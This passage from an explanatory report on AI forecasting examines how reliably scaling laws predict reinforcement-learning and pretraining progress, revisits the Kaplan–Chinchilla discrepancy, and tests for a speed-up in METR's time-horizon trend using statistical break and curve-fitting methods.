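Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the S-curve against a simpler rival, in which the score rises by a constant amount each time compute doubles:

$$R(C)=R_0+b\,\ln(C/C_{\text{ref}}).$$

This is the straight line that the S-curve resembles around its midpoint, and it has no ceiling. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once with 5,000 coding problems added. They fitted both laws to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350 to see which law predicted better. Because answers grew longer during training, the extra 150 steps nearly doubled the compute, measured in GPU-hours.

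Over the first 200 steps, the two laws, an S-curve and a straight line, were often nearly indistinguishable. Cheng and colleagues fitted both to scores on five tests in each run: MATH500 and two years of the AIME exam for mathematics, LiveCodeBench for coding and ACPBench for planning. R² ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 for the S-curve and from 0.85 to 0.98 for the straight line, and the two values differed by less than 0.04 on any one test.

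Adding a modest amount of code to the training data changed which law worked after step 200. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run with added code began to level off. The S-curve predicted that run's later scores on MATH500, AIME and ACPBench better than the straight line, which increasingly overshot.

How well the straight line and the S-curve fit the early data would have been a poor guide to which predicted the rest of the run better. In the mathematics run, the S-curve had a slightly higher R² on four of the five tests, but the straight line predicted the continuation better. In the run with code, the straight line had a slightly higher R² on ACPBench and one of the AIME exams, but the S-curve predicted the continuation better on both.

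The fitted ceilings were even less reliable. At step 200, the two runs scored almost the same on MATH500, 87.4% and 88.3%. The S-curve fits gave them ceilings of 100% and 90.4%, which would leave the first run about 13 points to gain and the second about two. The 100% ceiling was the highest value the fit allowed.

On LiveCodeBench, Cheng and colleagues fitted a ceiling of 48.5% for the run with added code when they measured compute in GPU-hours, but 38.0% when they counted training steps. The run scored 36.7% at step 200, so the remaining gain would be about 12 points by the first fit and about one point by the second. If GPU-hours were an exact power of the number of steps, both measures would give the same ceiling, and only B and C_mid would differ. Cheng and colleagues found that the relation was close to such a power, but the small departure from it moved the ceiling by ten points, so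 the data hardly constrained the ceiling. They caution that their fitted values do not establish long-run ceilings.

They also offer a theoretical reason why both laws fit. In their simplified account, a model first selects a strategy for a problem and then carries it out, and late in training it improves mainly by selecting valid strategies more often. They prove that both laws stay close to the resulting curve over a short enough stretch, with an error that shrinks with the square of the stretch's width. If the account is roughly right, both laws should fit well over a limited range, whichever holds later, so a good fit there can't be used to choose between them.

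Predictions were more reliable in mathematics, where both runs did most of their training, than in coding and planning. The average of the five tests followed a smoother curve than some of the individual tests did, so a forecaster who looks only at an average may overestimate how predictable any one ability is.

### Larger models and other tasks

Forecasting the rest of a run is of limited use to a laboratory that plans to train a larger model next. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, therefore looked at model size as well. They trained 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. For each size N they fitted

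$$\ln L=E(N)-k(N)\,\ln C,$$

where L is the share of problems the model gets wrong. The slope k(N) shows how fast errors fall as compute grows. From the models with up to 32 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues predicted the slope for the model with 72 billion, and the measured slope was close. They also report that fits to the early steps of a run predicted the rest of it.

The equation has no ceiling below 100%, because the error share shrinks towards zero. This seems to contradict the S-curve of Khatri and colleagues, who found clear ceilings near 0.6. Both could be right if the runs of Tan and colleagues covered mostly the steep part of the curve, and they do describe the almost constant slope as a feature of the rapid ascent. Their law may then fit that part well but fail later, as the power law did in the 100,000 GPU-hour run.

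Larger models learned more from the same compute, but the advantage grew more slowly beyond 32 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues describe this with another saturating curve,

$$k(N)=\frac{K_{\max}}{1+N_0/N},$$

which brings back the problem of the ceiling, this time for the slope. The largest model in the family has 72 billion parameters, so they could not check whether the flattening continues, as they acknowledge. Nor did the gains in mathematics carry over well. Coding and science scores barely rose, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

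How fast performance improves also depends on the kind of problem. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) measured how much training compute a model needs as problems require deeper reasoning. Compute grew as a power of the depth, with an exponent of 1.05 for the simplest logic and 2.60 for the most expressive. Doubling the depth therefore multiplied the compute by about two for the simplest logic and about six for the most expressive. The exponent also depended on the selection of training problems. In one setting, it was 1.33 when difficulty increased gradually and 2.36 when the model trained only on difficult problems. A slope measured on one type of task is therefore a poor basis for forecasting another, even with the same training method.

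He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, attempted a longer forecast for agents, which use software tools over several steps. They fitted their laws to runs with up to 8 units of compute on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, then predicted the result of a run with 32 units on a model with 14 billion parameters. They forecast a success rate of 51.7% on mathematics and code, and measured 51.3%.

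The match is impressive for four times the fitted compute and a larger model, but it is a single test. It may also not have been entirely blind, since He and colleagues estimated the effect of model size from a sweep that included the 14-billion-parameter model. A curve of performance against compute also holds only while the laboratory keeps to the compute allocation on which the curve is based. In the same experiment, two other ways of dividing the same compute between tasks, environments, repeated attempts and model size reached only 42.9% and 47.3%.

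### Forecasts far beyond the fitted range

The longest forecasts tested in reinforcement learning come from video games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small agents, not language models, to play Starpilot and Craftax. They rated the agents using Elo, a system developed for chess that measures strength by how often one player beats another. Because both games are single-player, an agent counted as beating another if it scored higher in the same copy of the game.

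Zheng and colleagues found that the best rating at each level of compute rose by roughly the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute. At ten times the largest amount of compute used in the fit, their forecasts missed by the equivalent of about 6 percentage points in win rate, too high in one game and too low in the other. At a hundred times the largest amount, they were about 11 points too high in both games.

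These errors are small for a hundredfold extrapolation, but they hide a slowdown. In Craftax, the fitted line rises by 224 rating points per tenfold increase in compute, but agents of the recommended size gained only 123 points between ten and a hundred times the fitted compute. A forecaster who extended the old slope from that last point would probably have greatly overestimated the gain from the next tenfold increase.

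When Zheng and colleagues fitted the games' ordinary scores instead of Elo ratings, the forecasts were much worse in both games, and in Craftax the line did not fit even the existing data. Elo ratings are easier to extrapolate, but they are harder to interpret because they compare agents with one another and do not show what an agent can do. A capability index for language models has the same trade-off.

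In Craftax, the ranking of two model sizes also reversed as compute increased. The larger model beat the smaller one at a low level of compute, lost to it at three times that level, and won again at ten times. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the agents were giving up fighting while they learned a more rewarding skill, which needs no extra capacity and so favoured the smaller model. They doubt that a single scaling law applies to every reinforcement learning task.

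Long forecasts are rare in RLVR because each data point is a separate and expensive training run. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple judged reinforcement learning too expensive to run in every setting, so they trained 849 models to imitate successful solutions instead. This let them withhold the quarter of runs with the most compute, some of which used 16 times the largest budget in the fit. Their law, which accounts for the variety of tools, tasks and databases, predicted the withheld scores with an average error of 0.03 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.17 for a version that counted only the number of tasks. The result suggests that long forecasts for agents are possible in principle, but imitation uses a fixed set of examples, whereas in reinforcement learning the model generates its own training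 data, which change as it learns.

The table lists the forecasts by how far they went beyond the fitted compute.

| Study | What it forecast | Multiple of the fitted compute | Result |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Rest of two runs | almost 2 | Good in mathematics, but the better law differed between runs |
| Khatri and colleagues | Rest of a run, smaller model | 2 | Close |
| Khatri and colleagues | Rest of a run, Scout | 2.8 | Close |
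| He and colleagues | New run on a larger model | 4 | Off by 0.4 points |
| Szot and colleagues | New runs, imitation only | up to 16 | Off by 0.03 on average |
| Zheng and colleagues | New runs, video games | 10 and 100 | Off by about 6 and 11 points in win rate |

The evidence supports forecasting the rest of a single RLVR run to about twice the compute used for the fit, and in one case to nearly three times. This applies when the recipe is stable, the problems are like those in training, and the curve has already begun to bend. The factor of four for new runs is based on one successful forecast.

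A forecast that extends to twice the current compute may cover only a few months. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI's reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold between o1 and o3. If compute grew tenfold in a year, it would double in under four months and reach 2.8 times its starting level in a little over five. A forecast several years ahead would also have to cover changes in model, data and recipe, any of which can shift the performance ceiling.

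## How long did the trends of language model pretraining take to settle?

Pretraining is the only earlier training regime for language models old enough for its first trend lines to have been thoroughly tested. The first influential ones were published in 2020. In 2022 another team overturned the most practical advice drawn from them, and researchers needed two more years to find the source of the error. Models, data and training methods have all changed since then, but those papers are still the closest precedent for the trend lines people now fit to RLVR results.

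### Two rules for spending more compute

A pretraining budget pays for model size and for text. Size, N, is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and the amount of text, D, is the number of tokens the model reads. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so compute is

$$C\approx 6ND .$$

With a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to be trained on less text. The best split between model size and amount of text gives the lowest loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text outside its training data. If the best model size grows as compute to the power a, the best amount of text grows as compute to the power 1 − a.

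In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), then mostly at OpenAI, estimated that the best model size grows as training compute to the power *a*, with *a* = 0.73. Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, some with over 16 billion parameters, and estimated *a* at about 0.5. Over a large increase in compute, even this fairly small difference in *a* leads to very different recommended model sizes.

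| For 1,000 times the compute | Kaplan and colleagues (a = 0.73) | Hoffmann and colleagues (a = 0.5) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model larger by a factor of | 155 | 32 |
| Text longer by a factor of | 6.5 | 32 |

Developers in those years trained very large models on comparatively little text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, while Gopher scored 60%. It also needed much less compute to run.

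### Three errors that tilted the line

Hoffmann and colleagues gave a plausible but mostly wrong explanation for why their results differed from those of Kaplan and colleagues. They attributed the difference to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for runs of every length.

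Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result and then changed one thing at a time. They found three causes of the discrepancy with Hoffmann's exponent, and correcting all three brought their own exponent into close agreement with it. Carefully lowering the learning rate wasn't essential for this agreement.

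The first cause was that Kaplan and colleagues had not counted the model's last layer, which turns the network's internal state into a probability for every possible next token. That layer accounts for much of a small model's compute but little of a large one's, so leaving it out made small models look even smaller than they were, and the best model size seemed to grow faster with compute than it did. For example, suppose that when compute grows 16-fold, the best size and the amount of text each grow fourfold, which is an exponent of 0.5. If leaving out the last layer makes the size appear to grow tenfold, compute appears to grow 40-fold, and the exponent comes out as ln 10 / ln 40 = 0.62.

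The second was that the warm-up, the initial phase when the learning rate rises from zero, had the same length in every run, which was far too long for the smallest runs. The third was that the other optimiser settings also stayed the same at every scale, although small models needed different ones.

Pearce and Song (2024) reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. They simulated Hoffmann's study with Kaplan's way of counting parameters and models as small as Kaplan's, and got an exponent close to Kaplan's.

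All these errors were largest in the smallest runs and shrank as the models grew. Such an error changes the slope of the fitted line without scattering the points around it, so neither a good fit nor more runs of the same kind can reveal it. The measurement problems in METR's time horizons are instead worst for the newest and strongest models, but their effect on the slope is just as hard to see.

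The exponent also hasn't settled on a single value, because it varies with the training data. *DeepSeek LLM* (2024) reported 0.45 for an early version of DeepSeek's training data, 0.52 for an improved version and 0.58 for a public collection of web text. With 1,000 times the compute, the best model would be 22, 37 or 54 times larger. All three exponents are much closer to Hoffmann's value than to Kaplan's, but a laboratory that changes its data has to measure the exponent again.

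Developers' goals also changed. Both rules minimise the cost of training and ignore the cost of running the model afterwards, which is considerable for a model with many users. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. Meta wanted the best small model it could get, even if training cost more, so its choice didn't contradict Hoffmann's result.

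### The replication

Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated their exponent in three ways, one of which was to fit an equation for the loss:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{P}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{Q}{D^{\beta}} .$$

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the penalties for a small model and for too little text. At the best split, moving a little compute from one to the other no longer helps, which requires αP/N^α = βQ/D^β. Together with C = 6ND this gives

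$$a=\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

The published values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, imply an exponent of about 0.45, and the stated 80% interval was 0.454 to 0.455. The other two methods gave 0.49 and 0.50.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data points from a published chart and repeated the fit. The original equation fitted the points poorly, and the confidence interval was implausibly narrow. An interval that narrow would require more than 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues had probably made fewer than 500. Because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, the interval was too narrow by a factor of about 35. Members of the original team then found that their fitting program had stopped too early.

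The new fit gives α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, which imply an exponent of 0.51, in line with the other two methods. For Gopher's compute budget, the original fit put the best model size at 40 billion parameters, while the corrected one puts it at about 70 billion, the size DeepMind chose for Chinchilla. The replication strengthened Hoffmann's main conclusion but discredited one of his error margins. A reader in 2022 could have seen the problem without any data, because the three methods' results differed by about 40 times the width of that interval. When there are several reasonable methods, the spread between their results is usually a better guide to the uncertainty than any single method's error margin.

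The corrected equation also lets us estimate how much compute Kaplan's rule wasted. If a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens is scaled up using 1,000 times the compute, the loss falls to 2.06 with Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 and to 2.03 with an exponent of 0.5. The difference is tiny, but the second rule could have reached 2.06 with less than half the compute. Loss changes very little near the best split between parameters and tokens, so a developer who followed the wrong rule still saw each larger model improve about as expected. The error probably lasted two years partly for this reason, and partly because few laboratories could afford to repeat large training runs with a different split.

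### What held up

The 2020 paper's most successful claim was its central one, that loss falls smoothly as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues found power laws, some spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11%. But two of their trends contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters, so they concluded that at least one had to fail by then.

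Later researchers added a floor to the law, like E in Hoffmann's equation. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes using this form to forecast GPT-4's final loss accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. No published RLVR forecast comes near that range. The best ones for a single run extend to two or three times the fitted compute. But the small models had used the same training method as GPT-4, so the result shows that loss is predictable under a fixed method but doesn't show how a change of method would affect it.

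Test scores were harder to predict than loss. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems well, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. But on another test, larger models had scored worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data on how test scores depend on pretraining loss and found a close fit to a simple linear relation in only 39% of cases.

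In pretraining, the loss followed a scaling law, and the loss is what training directly minimises. RLVR similarly optimises the pass rate directly, at least on problems like those in the training set. Predicting when AI can do a certain job also requires knowing how loss or pass rate relates to performance on that job, and in pretraining this relation was weaker than the scaling law for loss.

### OpenAI's loss record from 2022 to 2026

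Companies kept their losses secret, so outsiders could rarely check any of this on the strongest models until 22 November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record since GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to adopt the measure as a common basis for safety standards.

The chart shows log-perplexity, another name for the loss. To calculate it, one takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token, then averages the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of 0.69. OpenAI measured all its models on the same held-out sample of its own code.

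*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, for METR) fitted two connected straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Equivalently, the typical probability of the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and has risen by about 17% a year since.

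The published record covers only 13 models, and the fit leaves out an unreleased internal one. The fit has to estimate a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break from these few points, and the steep part spans less than ten months. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Much of that range may come from the early slope, which is so close to zero that small changes in it greatly change the ratio. If the early slope were 0.035 instead of 0.022, the ratio would drop to 4.5 without any change in the recent data. The loss has clearly been falling faster, but the estimate of "seven times faster" is uncertain.

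The standard scaling law makes a speed-up more surprising, because it predicts that steady growth in compute lowers the loss by less each year. In the corrected version of Hoffmann's equation, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks in proportion to C^−0.178, where C is training compute, split optimally between model size and data. If that part starts at 0.5 and compute quadruples every year, the loss falls by 0.11 in the first year, 0.09 in the second and 0.07 in the third. A speed-up must therefore come from a jump in compute, a better training recipe or a fault in the measurement.

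The jump has to be large. If effective compute (compute adjusted for improvements in method) had been growing by half each year, a sevenfold speed-up would require it to grow by a factor of at least 1.5⁷, or about 17, each year.

### Explanations for the faster decline

The most down-to-earth explanation, from the pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. On this account, solving the problem in early 2026 let OpenAI apply two years of accumulated research at once and use the computing capacity it had gained since. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would also have been long enough for another large run, since outside estimates put the biggest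 runs at three to four months. The commenter doesn't claim that this explanation is definitely true, only that any alternative has to be better.

Anthropic's data lend it some support. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because OpenAI's loss had been rather flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling. A backlog at one company would produce this difference, but it would not explain why Anthropic's curve steepened at all. Something common to both companies, such as better methods or AI's growing share of the research, may therefore also have contributed.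 The two companies measured loss on different data, so their levels can't be compared directly.

Some of the change could come from how the loss was measured. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens. The new one has a larger vocabulary, so it cuts text into fewer, longer tokens. Each token is harder to predict, so an equally good model would show a higher loss per token. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the higher loss would have hidden some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and made the early slope too flat. The whole decline from 2022 to early 2026 was only about 0.07, so even a small correction could change the ratio a good deal. The new tokenizer can't explain the steep decline in 2026 unless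 OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that a measurement artifact explains the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. The choice of test text could also affect the measurement, because if OpenAI put more code into its training data, the loss on its own codebase would fall more than the loss on other text. Raschka lists the share of code in the training mix among the unglamorous improvements that laboratories work on.

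A chart of loss against training compute, which Raschka also asks for, would help most. If the new models lie further along the old curve, OpenAI simply used more compute, and if they lie below it, the recipe improved. A chart against dates combines the effects of compute and recipe.

### What the old trend would have missed

A forecaster in February 2026 who knew OpenAI's losses and extended the 2022 to 2025 trend by nine months would have predicted that loss would fall by about 0.017. On METR's steeper line, it actually fell by about 0.117, a decline that would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

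An error band would not have covered the forecast's miss. For progress this slow, Farmer and Lafond's relation between speed and volatility suggests a volatility, K, of about 0.037 a year. With a little over three years of data, the 95% band nine months ahead would have been roughly ±0.07, and the forecast was off by 0.10. That relation comes from product costs, and applying it to a language model's loss is questionable, but a band based on a calm period in the series itself would probably have been even narrower.

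Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss, but that GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did in 2026. Someone fitting a trend to dates would have treated GPT-4.5 as an outlier, but considering compute would have given them evidence that larger pretraining runs still lowered the loss and that OpenAI mostly wasn't releasing models built that way. The flat trend reflected the company's choices and difficulties more than any limit of pretraining.

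In the earlier years, too, AI improved while pretraining loss stayed flat. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At the rate that held when Epoch AI launched its index, that 22-point difference corresponds to more than four doublings of the task time horizon. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, whose effect pretraining loss doesn't measure. Kaplan therefore considers loss a good tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but an incomplete basis for a limit on AI development.

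Ivanov estimated how much progress in capability pretraining loss doesn't capture in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among open-weight reasoning models, the capability index at a fixed pretraining loss rose 52% as fast as it did for the best of those models overall, with a 95% interval of 35 to 75%. On that estimate, about half of the progress would have continued without any improvement in loss. Ivanov got similar results with code, web text and mixed data, but isn't sure that they apply to the leading companies' closed models.

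The loss of OpenAI's models also shows a break that does not appear in the capability indices of Epoch AI and METR. Three METR researchers suggested a reason in a note of 5 December 2026, which Techkoll summarises. Models also differ in how well they use long answers, and improving this skill can raise test scores while the loss barely moves. If OpenAI's earlier models improved mainly in this way and its newer ones mainly through pretraining, the indices could have risen steadily while the loss barely changed at first and then dropped. METR presents this as a possible explanation, in a format that it reviews less strictly than its reports. If it is right, the steady capability trend of recent years combined two different sources of progress, and a forecaster who extends it assumes that whenever one source slows, another will speed up.

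## How can a lasting change of trend be told from a fluke?

The best-documented suspected change of trend is in METR's task time horizons. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* in March 2025 and reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also noted that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024, but only six models supported the faster figure. More than a year of further measurements also suggests faster growth. A lasting speed-up is now likely, but its size is still uncertain, so a forecaster has to decide how far to trust the new slope over the old one.

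A fluke and a lasting change of trend look alike at first. In a random walk with drift, a run of good years permanently raises the level but not the drift, so the series continues from the higher level at the old pace. A lasting change raises the drift itself. Only later data can separate the two, so measurements made after someone has suggested that the trend changed count for more than those that prompted the suggestion.

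### From six models to a faster trend

In August 2025, it was still unclear whether the trend had changed for good. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments for a horizon of eight hours by then, because companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, but GPT-5 reached 138 minutes on the task suite then in use. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jump.

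The January 2026 revision strengthened the case. The table shows METR's doubling times for three starting dates, with 95% intervals where METR gives them.

| Start of the series | Old task suite | Revised task suite |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figure for the whole record combines new estimates with old ones, because METR did not retest the models from before 2023. The figure stayed the same, but the data followed a straight line slightly less closely, as one would expect when a revision lowers the middle of a series and raises its end. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that by October 2026, after METR had added models from early 2026, the doubling time since 2023 was about 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158 days.

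The later the series starts, the faster the growth, which fits a speed-up. But the newest models appear in all three rows, so the rows are not independent evidence.

A cleaner test uses only what came after March 2025. A forecaster then could have started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the month before, with a time horizon of about one hour. The old trend, doubling every seven months, gives 3.1 hours just under a year later, while doubling every four months gives 7.2. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours, and Metavert lists its interval as 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The old trend's forecast is below that interval.

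The miss is within the error band of a random walk, though. With six years of data and a yearly volatility of 0.8, estimated from METR's own series, this forecast has a standard deviation of 0.84 in natural logarithms. The miss was ln(12/3.1) = 1.35, or 1.6 standard deviations. Misses at least that large, in either direction, should happen about one time in nine.

The unit of measurement could explain some of the speed-up, since Nguyen and Fithian found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. But it can't explain all of it, because the time horizon was already past that range when it grew from one hour to 12 in the year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That growth means a doubling every 3.2 months, or about every four months using the seven hours that METR got for Opus 4.6 from its private tasks alone. One possible bias remains untested. According to ErnestScribbler, METR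 may have timed stronger professionals on harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

### A bent line against a straight one

The usual test for a structural break, a lasting change in a trend's level or slope, compares a straight line with one that bends:

$$y(t)=a+b\,t+c\,\max(0,\;t-t_b).$$

Here y is the logarithm of the time horizon, t_b is the date of the bend and c is the change in slope. The bent line has two more adjustable numbers than the straight one, so it always fits at least as well. Analysts therefore charge it for them. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

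$$\mathrm{BIC}=n\ln\frac{\mathrm{RSS}}{n}+p\ln n,$$

where n is the number of points, p the number of fitted parameters and RSS the sum of the squared distances between the points and the line. The lower value wins. With 14 points, two extra parameters cost 2 ln 14 = 5.3, and the bent line has to reduce the sum of squares by at least 31% to make up for that.

One forum user ran this test on the record-setting models in METR's series, and the bent line did better. To check that the result did not depend on any single model, the user removed a random 20% of the points and refitted both lines, repeating this a few thousand times, and the bent line still did clearly better. Another user got the same ranking with the Akaike criterion, which adds a fixed penalty of 2 per parameter, and found that the bent line also did better than a smooth quadratic curve.

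A commenter experienced with such regressions objected that the date of a bend is rarely stable, and predicted that it would vary by several months. Across the refits, the median date was late April 2024, and the middle half fell between late February and early May. One in twenty fell at the start of 2023 or earlier, and almost none fell after mid-May. OpenAI didn't release o1-preview until September, and several models without built-in reasoning were already on the faster trend line.

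The estimated dates of the bend are less precise than they look. The later half cluster just before the release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, so the gaps between models probably influenced the date as much as the pace of progress did. In an earlier test, Epoch AI found that growth in its own capability index sped up by 90% in April 2024 and growth in METR's time horizons by 40% in October 2024, so two analyses of time horizons disagree by half a year. One commenter thought it would be reasonable to place the bend in mid-2024 if outside knowledge favoured that. Another suspected that reinforcement learning had already improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, before models showed long chains of reasoning.

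Others questioned the criterion itself. One called BIC arbitrary and proposed starting with explicit odds, such as four to one against a break, and updating them on the data. The update is easy to approximate because a BIC advantage of D for the bent line multiplies the odds of a break by about e^(D/2). With those starting odds, a break becomes as likely as not when D reaches 2.8, and 95% likely when D reaches 8.7. With 14 points, D reaches 8.7 only if the bent line cuts the sum of squares by 63%, twice the cut needed under BIC alone.

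None of these refinements addresses the larger problem that the test assumes independent noise, while a bend can also fit the chance movements of a random walk. In a long random walk with constant drift, adding a bend at the midpoint lowers the expected sum of squares by 37.5%. Choosing the bend's date to fit the data lowers it further, so with 14 points BIC will often be lower for a model with a break even when there is none. Deleting a fifth of the points doesn't prevent this, because the remaining points still follow the same path.

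If shocks are permanent, the right comparison is between the average yearly change before and after the suspected date. For periods of T₁ and T₂ years, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

$$K\sqrt{\frac{1}{T_1}+\frac{1}{T_2}} .$$

Metavert estimates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown tenfold a year since, which in natural logs are drifts of 1.1 and 2.3. With five years of data before the change, two years after it and a volatility of 0.8, the difference between the drifts has a standard error of 0.67, so they are 1.8 standard errors apart. That is suggestive at best, because analysts chose the date of the change after seeing the data. With the volatility of 0.2 measured since o1-preview, the same difference is seven standard errors.

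The higher volatility estimate may understate the evidence for a speed-up, because it counts part of any real break in the trend as noise. The lower estimate may be low because its window starts at a convenient point. METR's series alone therefore can't show whether the speed-up is lasting or a fluke, and the next step is to look at other measures of capability.

### Four measures and eight curves

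The most thorough comparison is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It tests four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022; the logarithm of METR's time horizon; an index built from several mathematics benchmarks; and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning tasks. For the last two, Epoch AI put all models on a common scale by assuming that model i answers question j correctly with probability

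$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}},$$

where θ is the model's ability, b the question's difficulty and a how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. METR's series is already logarithmic, so a straight line means that the time horizon is growing exponentially.

| Curve | Equation | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
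| Separate lines for reasoning models and others | a₁ + b₁t and a₂ + b₂t | Constant for each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Broken line | Straight, or with one break if BIC prefers it | Constant before and after a break |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Rises at a rate set by p |
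| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Multiplies by a fixed factor each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

Epoch AI ranked the curves by how well they predicted data left out of the fit. It fitted each curve to the earliest points, at least four or five, and recorded the curve's errors on later data. Then it added one point to the fit and repeated this until it ran out of data. This method, called an expanding window, imitates a forecaster who refits after every release. The first fits ended in January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the capability index, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML V2.

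Epoch AI measured each curve's errors in predicting the next point and all points within the next three, six, nine and 12 months. It decided beforehand to give the six-month errors the most weight, because six months was long enough to be a real forecast but short enough to test on the short record. To see whether the ranking depended on a few models, it dropped single points, or blocks covering 10% of the days, and ranked the curves again. A curve counted among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials.

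The choice of models could also create a false speed-up, for example if companies began to release models more often. Epoch AI therefore repeated its analysis with four versions of the data and reached the same broad conclusions each time: record-setting models, the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the best score available on each day, and the best score with straight lines drawn between records.

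In the data since 2023, three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up rather than a single straight-line trend. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. The reasoning models started from a higher level, and their line was roughly two to three times as steep. Because the split is based on how the models work, this result is more convincing than a line with a bend placed at whatever date best fits the data.

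But there are few independent tests. Fitting a trend line to reasoning models takes at least two models with different release dates, and OpenAI released the full o1 only in December 2024. Epoch AI published in April 2026, so at most 16 months of data could test that line, which is too short for three consecutive six-month forecasts. The three measures also rate many of the same models, so if o3 was unusually good for its date, it raised all three.

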